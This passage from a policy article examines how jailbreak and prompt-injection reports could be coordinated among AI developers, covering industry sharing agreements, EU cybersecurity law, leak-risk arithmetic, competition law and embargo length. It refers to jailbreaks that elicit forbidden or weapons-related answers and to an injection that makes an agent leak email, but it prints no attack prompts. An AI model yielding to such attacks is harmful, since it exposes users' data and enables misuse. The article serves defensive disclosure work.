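The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has arranged an agreement that lets its members share information more privately with one another. Members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use the agreement regularly for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share their most serious flaws or keep quiet, as in the four-developer calculation. The agreement also doesn't cover affected developers that aren't members.

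The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The center could warn a bank that its chatbot was vulnerable, but it is unclear whether it would pass a jailbreak report from one AI developer to another.

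### Does European law already provide an intermediary?

For ordinary vulnerabilities, Article 12 of the NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, requires each member state to choose one of its national computer security response teams as a coordinator. The coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary between a finder and a manufacturer if either asks. It identifies and contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder, and negotiates the timing of disclosure, including for vulnerabilities that affect several companies. Finders may ask to report anonymously.

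Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the national team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours. The authorities can then learn of a serious flaw even if the manufacturer would rather keep quiet.

Both laws define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, though neither was written with jailbreaks in mind. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent leak a user's email fits this definition fairly well. Mara's jailbreak is a doubtful case, because it gets a chatbot to give forbidden answers without breaking into anything. A chatbot that discriminates against some of its users probably doesn't fit at all, since there is no attacker.

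The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which may not include a chatbot that people use only through a website. Its 24-hour duty applies only once someone is exploiting the flaw, so a jailbreak that Mara has found but nobody has misused wouldn't trigger it.

Another EU law, the AI Act, requires reports of certain serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but only after harm has happened. A finder with an unused jailbreak can ask a national response team for help under NIS 2, but she can't be sure the team will consider it part of its job. An official statement that the teams should accept such reports would remove much of this doubt.

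### Three objections to telling everyone

The first is that every additional recipient is another possible leak. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a report and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

1 − 0.98^n

That is about 8% for four recipients, 22% for 12 and 38% for 24. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a coordinator should send a working jailbreak only to those who need it. A developer needs the prompt to fix a vulnerable model, but a short description without the prompt is enough for an incident database. FLARE-AI is designed to give developers the full technical details and databases only the public information.

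When an intermediary sells early warnings, its customers also learn about the flaws. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page lists flaws that affect multiple models and offers customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the reports that developers use to make repairs.

Leaving out a risky recipient also has a downside, though. If CERT/CC hadn't told DeepSeek about the 2025 jailbreaks, DeepSeek might have learned of them only when everyone else did, and its model would have remained open to misuse. Some would still object to sending a powerful jailbreak to a Chinese developer, because the Chinese government might demand to see it. Microsoft limited its early warnings to companies in some countries for a similar reason. The case for leaving a developer out is strongest when its model is too weak to do much harm even when jailbroken.

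The second objection concerns competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A warning that one prompt gets past the safeguards of four chatbots is unlikely to raise prices. But developers may reveal their release plans when they discuss repairs, and if they agree not to launch new models until all of them have fixed the flaw, that could look like an agreement to limit competition. A coordinator can reduce this risk by speaking to each developer separately and passing on only what the others need for their repairs.

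In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection, including an exemption from competition law, when they exchange information about cyber threats. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, warned that the Act's main protections were authorised only until 30 September. Even while in force, they might not cover a jailbreak that doesn't involve breaking into a system. Companies may also worry about confidentiality, their existing contracts, and what regulators might do with the information. The article advised them to consider these issues before sharing vulnerabilities with Gold Eagle.

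The third objection is that no embargo is long enough for some flaws. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may quickly block one class of jailbreaks but remain vulnerable to the next.

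A coordinator can justify an embargo even if it leads only to a partial fix. If a filter cuts the success rate of Mara's prompt from 60% to 2% within 45 days, the delay was useful. If nothing the developers try makes much difference, the right choice depends on whether anyone else could act on a warning. With a prompt injection, businesses could stop giving the vulnerable agent access to their email, so the coordinator should tell them about the problem even if the developers have no fix. But if a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, people can do very little with the details to protect themselves.

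In the weapons case, the coordinator could announce that a serious flaw remains unfixed but keep the technique secret, reviewing the secrecy every few months. This would resemble the open-ended secrecy that finders dislike in developers' non-disclosure agreements, but all the affected developers would have the report, and a body outside those companies would decide how long the secrecy lasts.

Open models are harder still because their developer can release a repaired version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. An embargo gives the developer time to prepare the new version and persuade businesses to switch to it, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old version.
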